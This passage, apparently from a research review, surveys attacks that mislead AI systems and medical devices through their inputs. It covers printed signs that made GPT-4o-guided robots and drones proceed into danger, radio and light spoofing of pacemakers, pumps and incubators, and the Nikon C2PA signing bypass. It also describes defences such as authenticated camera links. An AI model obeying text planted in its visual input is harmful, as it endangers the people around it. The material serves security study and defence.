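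The robot results come from photographs taken by the robot's own camera in different light and positions. The percentages measure how often the model answered "proceed" when another vehicle blocked the way, not how often the robot crashed. The comparison pictures had no sign, and a blank or irrelevant sign would have been a better comparison. But GPT-4o's explanations support the group's interpretation. In one case the model identified the obstacle and the risk of a crash, but output a command to continue because the sign suggested it was safe.

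The group also let a model guide a complete landing, but only in a simulator. The drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but landed on the dangerous one in 92% of runs when the sign was present.

Wording mattered more than appearance in the group's tests. Poorly chosen words never made GPT-4o pick the wrong car in the police search, however carefully the program chose the colours, but the attack worked 86.54% of the time with well-chosen words in a plain style. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a Spanish-English mix also worked in the driving tests, so people nearby might not understand a sign that the model can read.

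Güler and colleagues found the same weakness when they added a false diagnosis to pictures of moles. If a camera photographed a printed sign, the camera's digital signature would only help to prove that the sign was there.

These tests used a small robot and general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so they don't measure the danger to cars on the road today. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, says CHAI is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet, but advises manufacturers to guard against it as they rely more on such models. Telling a vehicle to ignore all writing would not be a good solution, because road workers use handheld signs to direct traffic.

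### Heart devices, infusion pumps and incubators

Well before most of this work on vehicles, researchers showed that medical sensors could be made to report false values. A pacemaker detects heartbeats as signals of a few thousandths of a volt, and the wires that carry these signals can also pick up radio waves. In *Ghost Talk* (2013), Foo Kune and colleagues used radio waves to send false signals to implantable heart devices on a laboratory bench.

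A pacemaker holds back its own pulse when it detects a natural beat, so a false beat can stop it from pacing. A defibrillator gives a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm, which false beats can imitate. Researchers caused both errors from as far as 1 to 2 metres away in open air. When they put the devices and wires in salt water, which is closer to conditions inside the body and so much more relevant to patients, the range fell to about 5 centimetres.

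An infusion pump is an easier target because its sensor is outside the body. Some pumps shine infrared light across a small chamber and count the drops of medicine falling through it by detecting the brief change each one makes in the light that reaches the sensor. In *This Ain't Your Dose* (2016), Park, Son and colleagues aimed extra infrared light at the drop sensors of two pumps. Enough light saturates such a sensor, keeping its output at the maximum so that a passing drop no longer changes it.

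When the sensor misses drops, the pump measures too low a flow and delivers more medicine. By controlling when the sensor could detect drops, the group made a pump deliver up to 3.33 times the intended amount over ten minutes, or as little as 0.65 times. After studying how the software handled the drop signal, they also avoided setting off the pumps' alarms. The attack worked on real medical equipment, but it required a light source aimed at the sensor and detailed knowledge of the pump.

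Later work extended the idea to temperature. Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Trick or Heat?*, used radio interference to change the temperature reading of an infant incubator from a distance. A radio wave swings rapidly between positive and negative voltages, so a filter should average it to zero. But a real amplifier isn't perfectly linear. If its input is $v$, its output is roughly

$$av + bv^2$$

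where $b$ is small. The first term still averages to zero, but the second is never negative when $b$ is positive. For a wave of strength $A$, it leaves a steady extra voltage of $bA^2/2$, which the filter lets through. The thermometer then reports a false but steady temperature.

If the reading is too low, the incubator heats a baby who is already warm enough. The group could make the incubator heat or cool without setting off its automatic temperature alarms. An alarm that uses the same reading has no other way to detect that the baby's temperature is wrong.

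### One false glucose reading

A learned controller can make a false reading more dangerous, because it uses the reading to predict later ones. An automated insulin system measures glucose every few minutes, forecasts its future level and chooses a dose. In an invented example, the patient's glucose is steady at 100 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), the target is 110 and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50.

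The sensor now reports 120 instead of 100. Suppose the model has learned that a change over five minutes usually continues for half an hour, so it adds six times the latest change to the current reading:

$$120 + 6 \times 20 = 240$$

The controller calculates a dose of $(240-110)/50 = 2.6$ units. Without the forecast, it would have given $(120-110)/50 = 0.2$ units. The false rise of 20 has made the dose 13 times as large, enough to push the patient's glucose dangerously low. If the next reading is correct, the controller will stop giving insulin, but it can't remove the insulin already delivered.

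Limits on single doses and on sudden changes in readings can prevent an error like this. A small, steady error is harder to detect. If the sensor always reads 50 too high, the trend looks normal. The controller keeps the displayed value near a healthy 110 while the true value settles near 60, which is low enough to need treatment. An alarm based on the same reading does not sound.

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates an attack on a glucose monitoring system that uses a learned model. The attack exploits a known weakness in the Bluetooth link between a glucose meter and an app to insert false values chosen to mislead the model. This is an injection attack, because the meter measured correctly and the false values entered the data afterward.

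A message authentication code (MAC) computed in the glucose meter could expose values inserted on the Bluetooth link, but not a false voltage created at the sensor, as in the attacks on heart devices, pumps and incubators.

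## Who could mount such attacks, and has anyone done so?

None of the sources covered here reports a confirmed case of someone misleading a medical AI system in patient care by changing the scene, lighting, lens or sensor. Researchers carried out all the attacks on skin cancer apps and medical sensors described so far. Someone with a real motive would compare such an attack with easier ways of getting the same result, which depend on who the attacker is.

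### Patients and app users

Patients have the best opportunity to alter what gets photographed, since they can draw on their own skin at home, but most of them want a correct diagnosis. The exceptions are after money or access to treatment. For example, a patient might want an insurer to pay for the removal of a harmless mole, or want a reassuring result before applying for life insurance. Drawing on the skin is not the easiest way to do either. A patient who wants a mole removed can say that it has been growing or bleeding, and one who wants a reassuring result can have a different mole photographed, unless clinic staff choose what to photograph.

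App users also control the camera, the light and the number of attempts. A user who fools their own app harms only themselves, so fraud makes sense only if an insurer or another outsider relies on the result. Even then, an edited screenshot or a photograph of somebody else's skin might be enough. Oda and Takemoto suggest that a rival company could want an app to fail, but the company would have to get stickers onto other people's phones, and it would be simpler, and legal, to publish an unflattering test of the app.

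### Clinicians, clinics and insurers

A clinic controls the room, the camera and the choice of pictures, and it may also have a financial motive. Finlayson and colleagues point out that American dermatologists usually earn a fee for each procedure, so a practice that removes more moles earns more. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary surgeries. Some clinics also practise "upcoding", recording whichever diagnosis or treatment code pays the most. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that US medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011.

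In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues predicted that insurers would respond by requiring an AI program to confirm a diagnosis before they pay. A dishonest dermatologist would then have to fool the program too. The group imagined the dermatologist altering image files, but marking the skin with a surgical pen might also work, since violet ink caused false alarms in Winkler and colleagues' test. Surgeons also have an innocent reason to draw on skin. Fooling the program only matters if insurers base payment on its answer, because otherwise a dermatologist can upcode without any image.

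The clinic could also submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues argue that skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could check whether a new picture matches the patient's earlier ones, or whether the clinic has already submitted it under another name. A manipulated picture of the right patient would pass both checks. A careful fraudster would also choose borderline cases, on which specialists disagree, so that an expert reviewing the file would not find the diagnosis odd.

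Larger sums are at stake in drug trials. By one estimate the group cites, the median cancer drug had earned $1.67 billion within about four years of approval. If a regulator accepted an AI program's measurements of tumours, the company running the trial would profit from scans that the program misread. Insurers might instead want a program to miss cases of diabetic eye disease, which could save them the cost of surgery. But an insurer normally receives the image after the clinic has taken it, so it would have to alter the file.

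An eye doctor could instead put a patterned patch on the camera's lens so that every patient appears to need treatment. Finlayson and colleagues tested patches by pasting them into image files. A patch designed on a separately trained network lowered accuracy on retinal photographs from 91.0% to 3.9%. A patch taken from a genuine picture of the wrong class lowered it only to 78.5%, so the designed pattern clearly mattered. On a real lens, the patch would be badly out of focus, like the dots that Li and colleagues used, so these figures are weak evidence about a patch on a retinal camera.

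### Suppliers and outsiders

A company that makes microscope slides or protective films for cameras could reach thousands of devices without entering a hospital. So far, researchers have only proposed tampering with slides. The supplier wouldn't know whose tissue would end up on which slide, so it could cause errors but not choose the victims. Such an attack would suit sabotage or extortion better than fraud. The supplier would also risk losing customers, and a saboteur on its staff could do plenty of harm simply by supplying dirty or badly made glass.

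Ransomware (software that locks data until the victim pays) is a well-tried way for outsiders to make money from a hospital. A sticker on one camera's lens would give a criminal far less to bargain with. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* recounts how somebody at Ireland's Health Service Executive clicked on an email in March 2021. Eight weeks later, ransomware struck all 54 of the country's acute hospitals, and staff wrote reports by hand.

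In the same article, Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno describes a possible future version, in which a criminal mixes false scans into a hospital's data and demands payment for a list of them. This scenario would be a digital-stage attack.

### The case against realistic attackers

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubted that attackers would bother to design subtle changes. One of their examples is the altered stop sign. The pattern takes expertise to design and may fail on the car's actual software. But anyone can knock the sign over, and then no car will detect it from any angle or in any light. Wind also blows signs down, so designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing ones anyway.

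They looked for a real product where an attacker would need to make a change that nobody could tell from the original, and found no compelling example. Finlayson's drug company comes close, because it might have to release its scans for public inspection. But the public would see only the altered scans, with no originals to compare them with, so the scans would only have to look ordinary. The same is true of a mole photographed through a sticker, since no unaltered version of that photograph exists.

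In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion from experience in computer security. A white-box attacker calculates gradients to determine which way to change each pixel value. The group obtained about 9,000 phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) that a security company's AI detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks.

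This sample can't settle the matter, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-designed adversarial page could be misclassified with high confidence, and the company would have had no reason to set it aside for an expert. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris make the sceptics' case about medicine in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025). They argue that someone who wants to change a cancer diagnosis could alter the medical record considerably more easily than they could alter the image undetected.

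They also calculate when it pays to replace an ordinary model with one trained to resist attacks, which is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by switching. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the resistant model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Then switching reduces the number of errors only if

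$$z < A\,p$$

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and one input in every 100 is an attack, the resistant model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. At one attack in 10,000 inputs, the acceptable loss of accuracy is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If an error caused by an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss at one attack in 100 rises from 0.95 to about 8.7 percentage points. These figures leave out the computation needed to train a resistant model, which can take 100 to 1,000 times as much as training an ordinary one. The calculation is sound under its assumptions, but nobody has a good estimate of $p$, the fraction of inputs that are attacks, for medical images.

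### A pen needs no password

The comparison with altering a medical record is most convincing for an attacker who wants to edit image files and knows the model's internals. Someone with a pen or a sticker doesn't need access to the hospital's network or any knowledge of the model, whereas changing a record requires a login or a break-in, and the system may log the change. Raff and colleagues themselves class white-box evasion, in which an attacker who knows the model's internals alters its inputs to fool it, as impractical for most purposes, but they rate black-box and grey-box evasion as realistic.

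An attacker also doesn't have to calculate gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, a 2025 paper on software that recognises malicious files, notes that an attacker could find a working input by trial and error. Kügler and colleagues' red dots worked without any search. If real attackers prefer simple methods, as the sceptics say, crude marks deserve more attention than faint perturbations.

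A survey of 271 practitioners who build AI systems, 15.5% of whom worked for healthcare companies, supports part of the sceptics' case (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*). Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, but 34.6% reported enough access for a black-box one. Most of the black-box methods the researchers compared need between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and only 4.8% of the practitioners allowed a number in that range. Systems more often allowed no attempts, fewer than 100 or an unlimited number.

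These answers cover the forms of access that practitioners know about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be greater. For example, a clinic could truthfully say that outsiders can't submit images to its AI, even though any patient can change what is on the skin that its camera photographs.

However, some easier alternatives remain, such as submitting whichever of several genuine photographs best suits the attacker, which also needs no network access and costs even less than ink. A designed sticker is worth the effort mainly for someone who needs the same wrong answer on many pictures, such as a clinic that bills for hundreds of moles.

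### What the incident record contains

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples in any field. Their search is now more than three years old. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting intruders on computer networks, repeats their view that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. It cites the same group and doesn't add an independent search.

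Evasion by simpler means does happen. Spammers have long reworded messages to get past filters, and Grosse and colleagues cite earlier reports of evasion attacks on AI systems in practice. A 2023 draft of the paper by Raff and colleagues includes a case labelled "Government Tax Theft" and classes it as black-box evasion. The label suggests a real crime for profit, but not one involving medical images.

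Recapture has been documented in video piracy. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches and must get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Some crop the picture, and others film a television screen showing the match. The viewers know that the picture is worse and don't mind, so the pirates don't need to make subtle changes.

The closest parallel to a skin cancer app is a remote identity check, in which a bank or public office asks applicants to film their faces with a phone. The applicant controls the scene and the device, and usually nobody is watching. A fraudster can hold a mask, a photograph or a screen in front of the camera, or use an injection attack to feed the app a prepared video, which is the only one of these methods that a hardware check could expose.

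Gilmer and colleagues discuss a related case, a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face. The thief can show the phone anything, and Gilmer and colleagues note that people had already successfully attacked the iPhone X's face recognition. They argue that an attacker who also has to fool a guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned spectacles that mislead only the computer.

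Raff and colleagues make a similar objection to a printed patch worn on a hat to prevent face recognition. The patch worked much less well on other recognition models, and an obvious sticker on the forehead may draw attention to the wearer. A dot on a phone's lens or a pen mark beside a mole is much less conspicuous.

### Why a low count proves little

The Irish hospitals knew at once that they had been attacked, because their computers stopped working. A wrong answer about a mole causes no such disruption. The patient may learn months later that the mole was a melanoma, and the clinic will probably blame the mistake on the software's limits. By then the ink has washed off, and the phone may have been replaced. Nobody altered the stored photograph, so comparing it with a backup would not reveal the attack.

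An invented example gives an idea of how many attacks could go unrecorded. Suppose that 100 attacks succeed each year, that clinics notice one wrong answer in ten, that they check one in 20 of those for tampering, and that half of the checks find the cause. The expected number of confirmed cases per year is

$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

or one every four years. The chance of a year with no confirmed case is then about 78%, whereas with no attacks at all it would be 100%. One quiet year therefore hardly helps to tell the two situations apart. Ten quiet years would be better evidence, because the chance of getting them despite 100 attacks a year is only about 8%. With 10 attacks a year, it would again be about 78%.

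The lack of reports is not evidence that many attacks have gone undetected either. Most people with the best access have little reason to attack, and many with a motive have simpler ways to cheat. Unexplained errors are also poor evidence of attacks, because skin cancer networks make such errors on ordinary photographs too.

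## How can hardware prove that an image came from a particular sensor?

In most phones and many other devices, the image sensor sends pixels to the processor over a MIPI CSI-2 link that neither encrypts nor authenticates them, so an attacker who opens the device could disconnect the sensor and inject a video instead. CSI-2 (Camera Serial Interface 2) is a standard from the MIPI Alliance, an industry group that develops connections between chips.

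In the white paper *Signing Right Away*, Jang (2025) points out that shops openly sell adapters that turn a computer's video output into a CSI-2 signal. If an attacker connected one in place of the sensor, a device that signs its recordings would put a genuine signature on a false video. Jang calls the attack practical but reports no test of it on a finished phone or camera. The adapter would probably also have to respond to the processor's commands to the sensor, such as changes to the exposure.

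The protection has to begin at the sensor. A signature on the finished file can't solve this problem, because the processor adds it after the false video has arrived.

### From the sensor to a signed file

When a protected device starts up, the sensor and the processor first check each other's identity. In one common arrangement, each holds a private key and a certificate, a document in which the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. The processor sends the sensor a random number, the sensor signs it, and the processor checks the signature. The sensor then tests the processor in the same way. A video adapter has no private key, so it fails the test. Replaying a recording of an earlier exchange also fails, because the random number is new each time.

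The two chips then agree on a session key, a temporary secret that they use until the device shuts down. They use it to create message authentication codes (MACs), which take much less computation than digital signatures. This matters because a video sensor may have to protect 30 or more frames a second.

The sensor numbers each frame and computes a MAC from the number and the pixels. The processor checks the MAC inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system, so malicious software in the operating system can't read the key or skip the check. If the MAC is valid, the TEE turns the raw pixels into an ordinary picture and signs the file with the device's private key.

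A toy MAC shows how the check responds to different attacks. Suppose a frame has only two pixels, with values 12 and 30, and the sensor calculates

$$\text{tag} = (12k + 30k^2 + m) \bmod 101$$

where "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. The secret number $k$ is 7. Both chips also derive a secret number $m$ from the session key and the frame number, and get 40 for frame 1 and 65 for frame 2. The tag for frame 1 is the remainder of 1,594, which is 79.

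| What reaches the processor | Tag sent with it | Tag the processor calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genuine frame 1 | 79 | 79 | Accepted |
| Frame 1 with the second pixel altered to 31 | 79 | 27 | Rejected |
| Frame 1 replayed as frame 2 | 79 | 3 | Rejected |
| A substituted frame with pixels 50 and 60, sent as frame 2 | A guess | 22 | Rejected unless the guess is 22 |

An attacker who replays frame 1 without changing its number also fails, because the processor has already accepted a frame 1. A recording from yesterday fails because the session key has changed. In the toy version, a guess has a 1 in 101 chance of succeeding. AES-GMAC, a real method based on a similar principle, uses 128-bit numbers, so the chance of guessing a full-length tag is about 1 in $3 \times 10^{38}$.

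The attacker can still cut the wire. The system then has no picture, which is usually safer than a false one but could stop a car or interrupt an examination.

The sensor's MAC can't be used to verify the finished photograph, because colour correction and compression change nearly every pixel. Outsiders have to rely on the final signature, which is mathematically valid whether or not the TEE checked the frames first.

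### The industry standard for the camera link

In October 2024, the MIPI Alliance (2024) released its Camera Security Framework, which adds authentication and integrity checks to CSI-2. The alliance's chair said companies had previously had to rely on proprietary solutions. The framework is mainly for cars, where long cables connect cameras, radar and LiDAR to the computers that use their data, but other devices with CSI-2 sensors can also use it.

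The protection runs from the sensor chip to the processor chip, so it doesn't depend on the security of any chips in between. According to MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework*, the components identify themselves with certificates or a preinstalled secret key, and a manufacturer can require the check in one direction or both. The framework uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an existing standard for computer equipment, to handle these checks and the session keys.

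Manufacturers can choose between two sets of cryptographic methods. The "efficiency" set uses a MAC called AES-CMAC, without encryption, and suits sensors with limited hardware, which typically send less than 2 gigabits a second. The "performance" set uses AES-GMAC, with optional encryption, and suits faster sensors that have dedicated security circuits. A camera that sends 60 images a second, each with 8 million 12-bit pixels, produces about 5.8 gigabits a second.

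Both sets allow keys of 128 or 256 bits. Without encryption, someone who taps the cable can see the image, but altering it undetected is no easier.

Manufacturers can also decide how much of each frame to protect. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes a range from encrypting and checking the whole frame to checking only part of it, or none, and the setting can change from one frame to the next. Checking less of the frame reduces power use and heat, but it can miss an attack. In the stop sign attack that Oyama and colleagues described, the false mark was in the corner of the picture, so a check that left out that corner would miss it. A buyer therefore can't tell how much of the image a product protects just from the manufacturer's claim that it supports the framework.

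Only members of the MIPI Alliance can read the full specifications, so outsiders also can't easily judge how the framework deals with replayed frames. The alliance's *MIPI CSE*, a page on the specification that protects the image data, lists a frame counter among the functional safety features, which detect accidents such as lost or duplicated frames. The sensor applies these features after the security ones, and if the MAC doesn't cover the counter, an attacker could rewrite it. The security part may well have its own replay protection, since AES-GMAC needs a fresh number for every tag.

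Even with every option switched on, the framework's protection ends at the processor. With it, a car's computer has good reason to trust its camera, but no one outside the car can use the framework to check a saved picture.

### Carrying the protection into the file

Jang's proposal protects both the link between the sensor and the processor and the finished file. The two components authenticate each other, and the sensor encrypts each frame and sends it with a message authentication code (MAC) and a number that prevents replay of old frames. The processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) checks and decrypts the frame, processes it and signs the result. Unsigned pixels never reach the main operating system. The signed record would also include details such as whether the sensor had authenticated itself, and an attestation of the firmware running in the TEE.

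Most of this remains a plan. Jang's prototype connected a camera module to a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, through an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The FPGA computed the MAC, but needed about 10 million clock cycles for one frame of 1920 by 1232 pixels. At 30 frames a second, that comes to

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 30 = 300{,}000{,}000$$

cycles a second. The FPGA would have had to run at 300 MHz or more, which was beyond the practical limits of the design. The Raspberry Pi also didn't support the type of data packet that Jang had chosen for the tag, so he had to disguise the tag as image data. The prototype didn't include the TEE.

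Jang concludes that FPGAs without dedicated encryption circuits can't protect high-resolution video in real time, but one slow circuit isn't enough to show that. His design needed about four clock cycles per pixel. Oyama and colleagues used an FPGA to compute a different kind of MAC at one pixel per cycle, although their images were only 640 by 480 pixels.

His revised plan relies on security hardware already in phone chips. As evidence that this can work, he cites Truepic's Foresight system, which uses a Qualcomm chip's trusted execution environment (TEE) and secure image processing to produce authenticated photographs.

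### A key from the sensor's own irregularities

Many image sensors have no memory that keeps data when the power is off, so they can't store a key. Oyama and colleagues derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences between pixels, which makes their sensor a physically unclonable function (PUF).

Every pixel contains a small amplifier, and no two amplifiers are exactly alike. A camera normally subtracts these differences because they would leave a fixed pattern on the picture. In PUF mode, the sensor measures them while holding the pixels in a reset state so that light has no effect. It compares pairs of pixels, one above the other, and records a 1 or a 0 depending on which value is higher. The prototype gets 704 bits from four rows of 352 pixels. Another sensor of the same model would give different bits, so an attacker couldn't simply swap it in.

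Some bits change from one start-up to the next because of electrical noise. In the group's earlier tests, which allowed for changes in voltage and temperature, the error rate was 1.62%. Even one changed bit would produce a completely different key, so the processor has to obtain the sensor's latest reading exactly, without the sensor sending it openly.

In an invented five-bit example, the processor stored the reading 10110 when the device was set up, but today the sensor reads 10010. The sensor generates a random bit, say 1, and repeats it to make 11111. It then combines this with today's reading by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, and sends the result, 01101, to the processor.

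The processor combines 01101 with its stored 10110 and gets 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so it decodes the sensor's random bit as 1. It then combines 01101 with 11111 to recover today's reading, 10010. The sensor and processor both hash this reading to make the key. Someone who intercepts 01101 can narrow the reading down to two possibilities but can't tell which is right. In the real system, the random part has 132 bits instead of one, so there are far too many possibilities to try.

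The prototype divides the 704 bits into 22 blocks of 32 and can correct up to seven errors in each. If errors occur independently, the chance that the two sides fail to agree on a key is

$$22 \times P(\text{more than 7 errors in 32 bits}) \approx 7.76 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one start-up in 1.3 million. This is just below the limit of one in a million that the group took from earlier work.

In a new test, Oyama and colleagues read 132,000 blocks, and the worst had four errors. At an error rate of 1.62%, about 20 of those blocks should have had five or more, so the conditions were probably milder than in the earlier tests. The group tested in only one environment and says the system still needs testing in others.

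The MAC itself adds little overhead. The sensor delivers one pixel per clock cycle, and the circuit processes 57 pixels at a time. The paper gives the processing time as 26 cycles in one place and implies 31 in another, but either way, the circuit finishes before the next 57 pixels arrive. It needs only 576 bits of extra memory, while storing the whole frame would take about 3 million. The tag replaces 52 unused pixels near the edge of the sensor, so it doesn't make the transmission longer. The paper gives no times in seconds for key generation or for the processor's software check, so the total delay is unknown.

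The check caught both sizes of alteration that the group tried. The processor ran the check in OP-TEE, an open-source TEE for Arm processors. But an FPGA beside the sensor computed the MAC, and the image travelled over a USB cable instead of CSI-2. The image also passed through the ordinary operating system before reaching the TEE, and no AI model processed it. The experiment is good evidence that the key and the check work, but it did not test a finished sensor or the complete protection against malicious software.

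The paper also doesn't describe a frame number, so an attacker could record a frame with its MAC and resend it, and the check would pass as long as the key stayed the same. Including a counter in the MAC would prevent this.

| | MIPI Alliance | Jang | Oyama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the keys | Certificates or a preinstalled secret | Mutual authentication for the link, a device key for the file | Differences between pixels |
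| Encryption of the link | Optional, for faster sensors | Yes | No |
| Protection against replay | Not clear from public descriptions | Frame numbers or other one-time values | None described |
| Who can check the image | The device's processor | Anyone with the public key | The device's processor |
| Stage reached | Published standard | Partial prototype | Laboratory prototype |

### What a C2PA signature shows

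Jang's design would store its signed record in the format of C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity's open standard, which several camera makers already use. The camera puts a hash of the picture in a record called a manifest, along with details such as the camera model and the time, and then signs the manifest with its private key.

Someone who receives the picture can recompute the hash, check the signature and look up who issued the camera's certificate. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so someone can crop the picture without losing its earlier history.

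A successful check shows that the holder of a particular key signed the manifest and that the image still matches it. Whether it also shows that the pixels came from the sensor depends on the camera's internal design. It can't if the camera signs whatever its software supplies. No signature can rule out recapture or a sticker on the lens. *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein*, an article in the German photography magazine DOCMA, likewise distinguishes a picture's origin from its truth.

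Canon warns that the capture time in the manifest may be wrong because its cameras take it from their internal clocks. Canon's system also adds a timestamp from an independent authority, which can prove that the signed file existed by a certain time but not when the camera took the picture.

A missing manifest proves very little. Anyone can remove it from a genuine photograph, and most photographs never had one.

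### Keys taken from Canon and Nikon cameras

Camera makers offered photo signing before C2PA existed. Jang reports that the security company ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras, which compromised both companies' authentication systems. He cites ElcomSoft's own announcements from November 2010 and April 2011, but cites no confirmation from either manufacturer.

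Someone with a camera's signing key can sign any picture on an ordinary computer. The forgery passes the check because the signature comes from the right key. This is the reason for keeping keys in a TEE or a separate security chip.

### How a Nikon camera signed a picture it had not taken

Protecting the signing key is not enough if the camera can be made to sign the wrong data. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III in August 2025 and said users would be able to prove that a photograph came from a Nikon camera. The owner had to request a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it into the camera.

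Within about a week, a photographer named Adam Horshack found a way around the check. As he explained in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025), the camera's multiple-exposure function can blend a new exposure with an older raw file from the memory card. The camera signed the blended picture even when the older file came from a camera without C2PA. In his first demonstration, that file was a photograph of a screenshot.

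Horshack then wrote software that converted an ordinary digital image to Nikon's raw format, and used it to get his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The picture came out in only two tones because, according to his account in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, he had not yet written a proper colour conversion.

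The private key never left the camera. A MAC on the link from the sensor wouldn't have helped either, because the false pixels came from the memory card. To prevent this, the camera would have to refuse to sign any picture that contained pixels from elsewhere. Nikon had a similar rule that pictures edited in the camera don't receive provenance information, but the multiple-exposure function bypassed this rule.

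Nikon suspended the service with a notice that PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) dates to 5 September. Later that month, Nikon emailed registered users that it had confirmed a technical issue on 4 September and would invalidate all the certificates issued so far. The email, which Nikon Rumors published in full, said the credentials on users' pictures "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

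This also affected honest photographers, because their signatures came from the same cameras and used the same certificates as any forgeries. Nikon couldn't withdraw trust from the forgeries alone. An independent timestamp wouldn't have separated the two either, because the flaw had existed since the service began.

The withdrawal was also slow to take effect. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that cameras continued to sign pictures until their owners reconnected them to Nikon's cloud. Verification tools could check whether a certificate had been withdrawn, but this check was off by default, so Horshack's forgeries still passed unless he turned it on. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn it on by default.

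The signatures in Nikon's case correctly identified the camera, so the case isn't evidence that C2PA's cryptography is weak. It shows that someone who checks a picture needs to know which images the camera will sign and whether its certificate is still valid. A clinic or insurer that accepts signed photographs would need software that checks the certificate automatically.

### Hardware support in 2026

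Signed photographs are now fairly easy to produce, although some manufacturers charge for them. In May, Canon (2026) began introducing a system that owners pay to activate. It is available in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for two professional cameras, and is mainly for news organisations. The news agency Reuters tested both cameras before the launch and found that they produced provenance data reliably, but in its announcement Canon doesn't mention any attempt to forge the data.

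Sony has opened a similar service to the public. Galaxus' *Sony launches authenticity proof for photos* lists ten compatible cameras and puts the cost of the licence and a basic subscription at almost 100 Swiss francs a year. Google's current Pixel phones add C2PA data to every picture from their camera app at no extra charge. Nikon appears to be further behind, as DOCMA described it as still working on such functions when Canon launched its system.

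The Phoblographer reports that Leica adds a dedicated signing chip to the camera, while most other manufacturers add signing through firmware. A separate chip can protect the signing key better, but it would still sign a false picture if the rest of the camera sent it one.

The rules for certificates have become stricter too. SSL.com's *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026), a press release from a company that sells certificates, says that C2PA's new conformance programme requires products to sign with certificates from trusted issuers. The requirement makes it harder for someone to invent a camera maker and sign pictures in its name, but it wouldn't have stopped Horshack, who used a genuine camera and certificate.

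Protection for the link between the sensor and the rest of the system is at an earlier stage. In December 2025, the MIPI Alliance released the part of its framework that protects commands to the sensor, such as changes to exposure. Its *What's New in MIPI Security* describes updates planned for 2026 that would halve the number of security exchanges at start-up. A quick start-up matters in a car because the driver may want to use the rear camera moments after starting the engine.

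Chip makers have begun to build the framework into products. Synopsys' *Securing Camera Data* describes a ready-made design for the image-protection part that other companies can include in their chips. Sensor Tips describes a car image sensor, the OX08D20, that supports the same specification. Mass production is planned for the last quarter of 2026, so cars that contain the sensor will appear later, and their makers will still have to turn on the protection.

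These announcements mention medical imaging mostly as a possible later use. Canon says it is exploring healthcare. In *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements* (2025), Hawkes and Wietfeldt, who lead the MIPI group that wrote the framework, mention endoscopy (examining the inside of the body with a small camera) among the new uses of image sensors. Neither source names a medical camera that already authenticates its sensor.

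## What protects medical images, and what must device makers do?

Medical scanners can digitally sign their images under DICOM, the standard for storing and sending medical images. Hospitals appear to use this feature rarely, and neither US nor EU law requires it. A signature can expose a digital-stage attack in which somebody alters a scan on its way from the scanner to the doctor, but it can't detect ink added to a mole before the photo is taken.

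### Tumours added to CT scans

*CT-GAN* (2019) is the best-known demonstration of such an attack. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to add lung cancer to CT scans and to remove it. In a GAN, one neural network makes images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training against the second network makes the first one's images more convincing.

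One of their GANs learned from real lung nodules (small round growths) 10 to 16 mm across, and another from harmless ones under 3 mm. To alter a scan, the software cuts out a small cube, blanks its centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It then adds noise to hide any blurring and pastes the cube back. A lung scan can contain 157 million points, but the GAN processes a cube only 32 points wide, so the change takes milliseconds.

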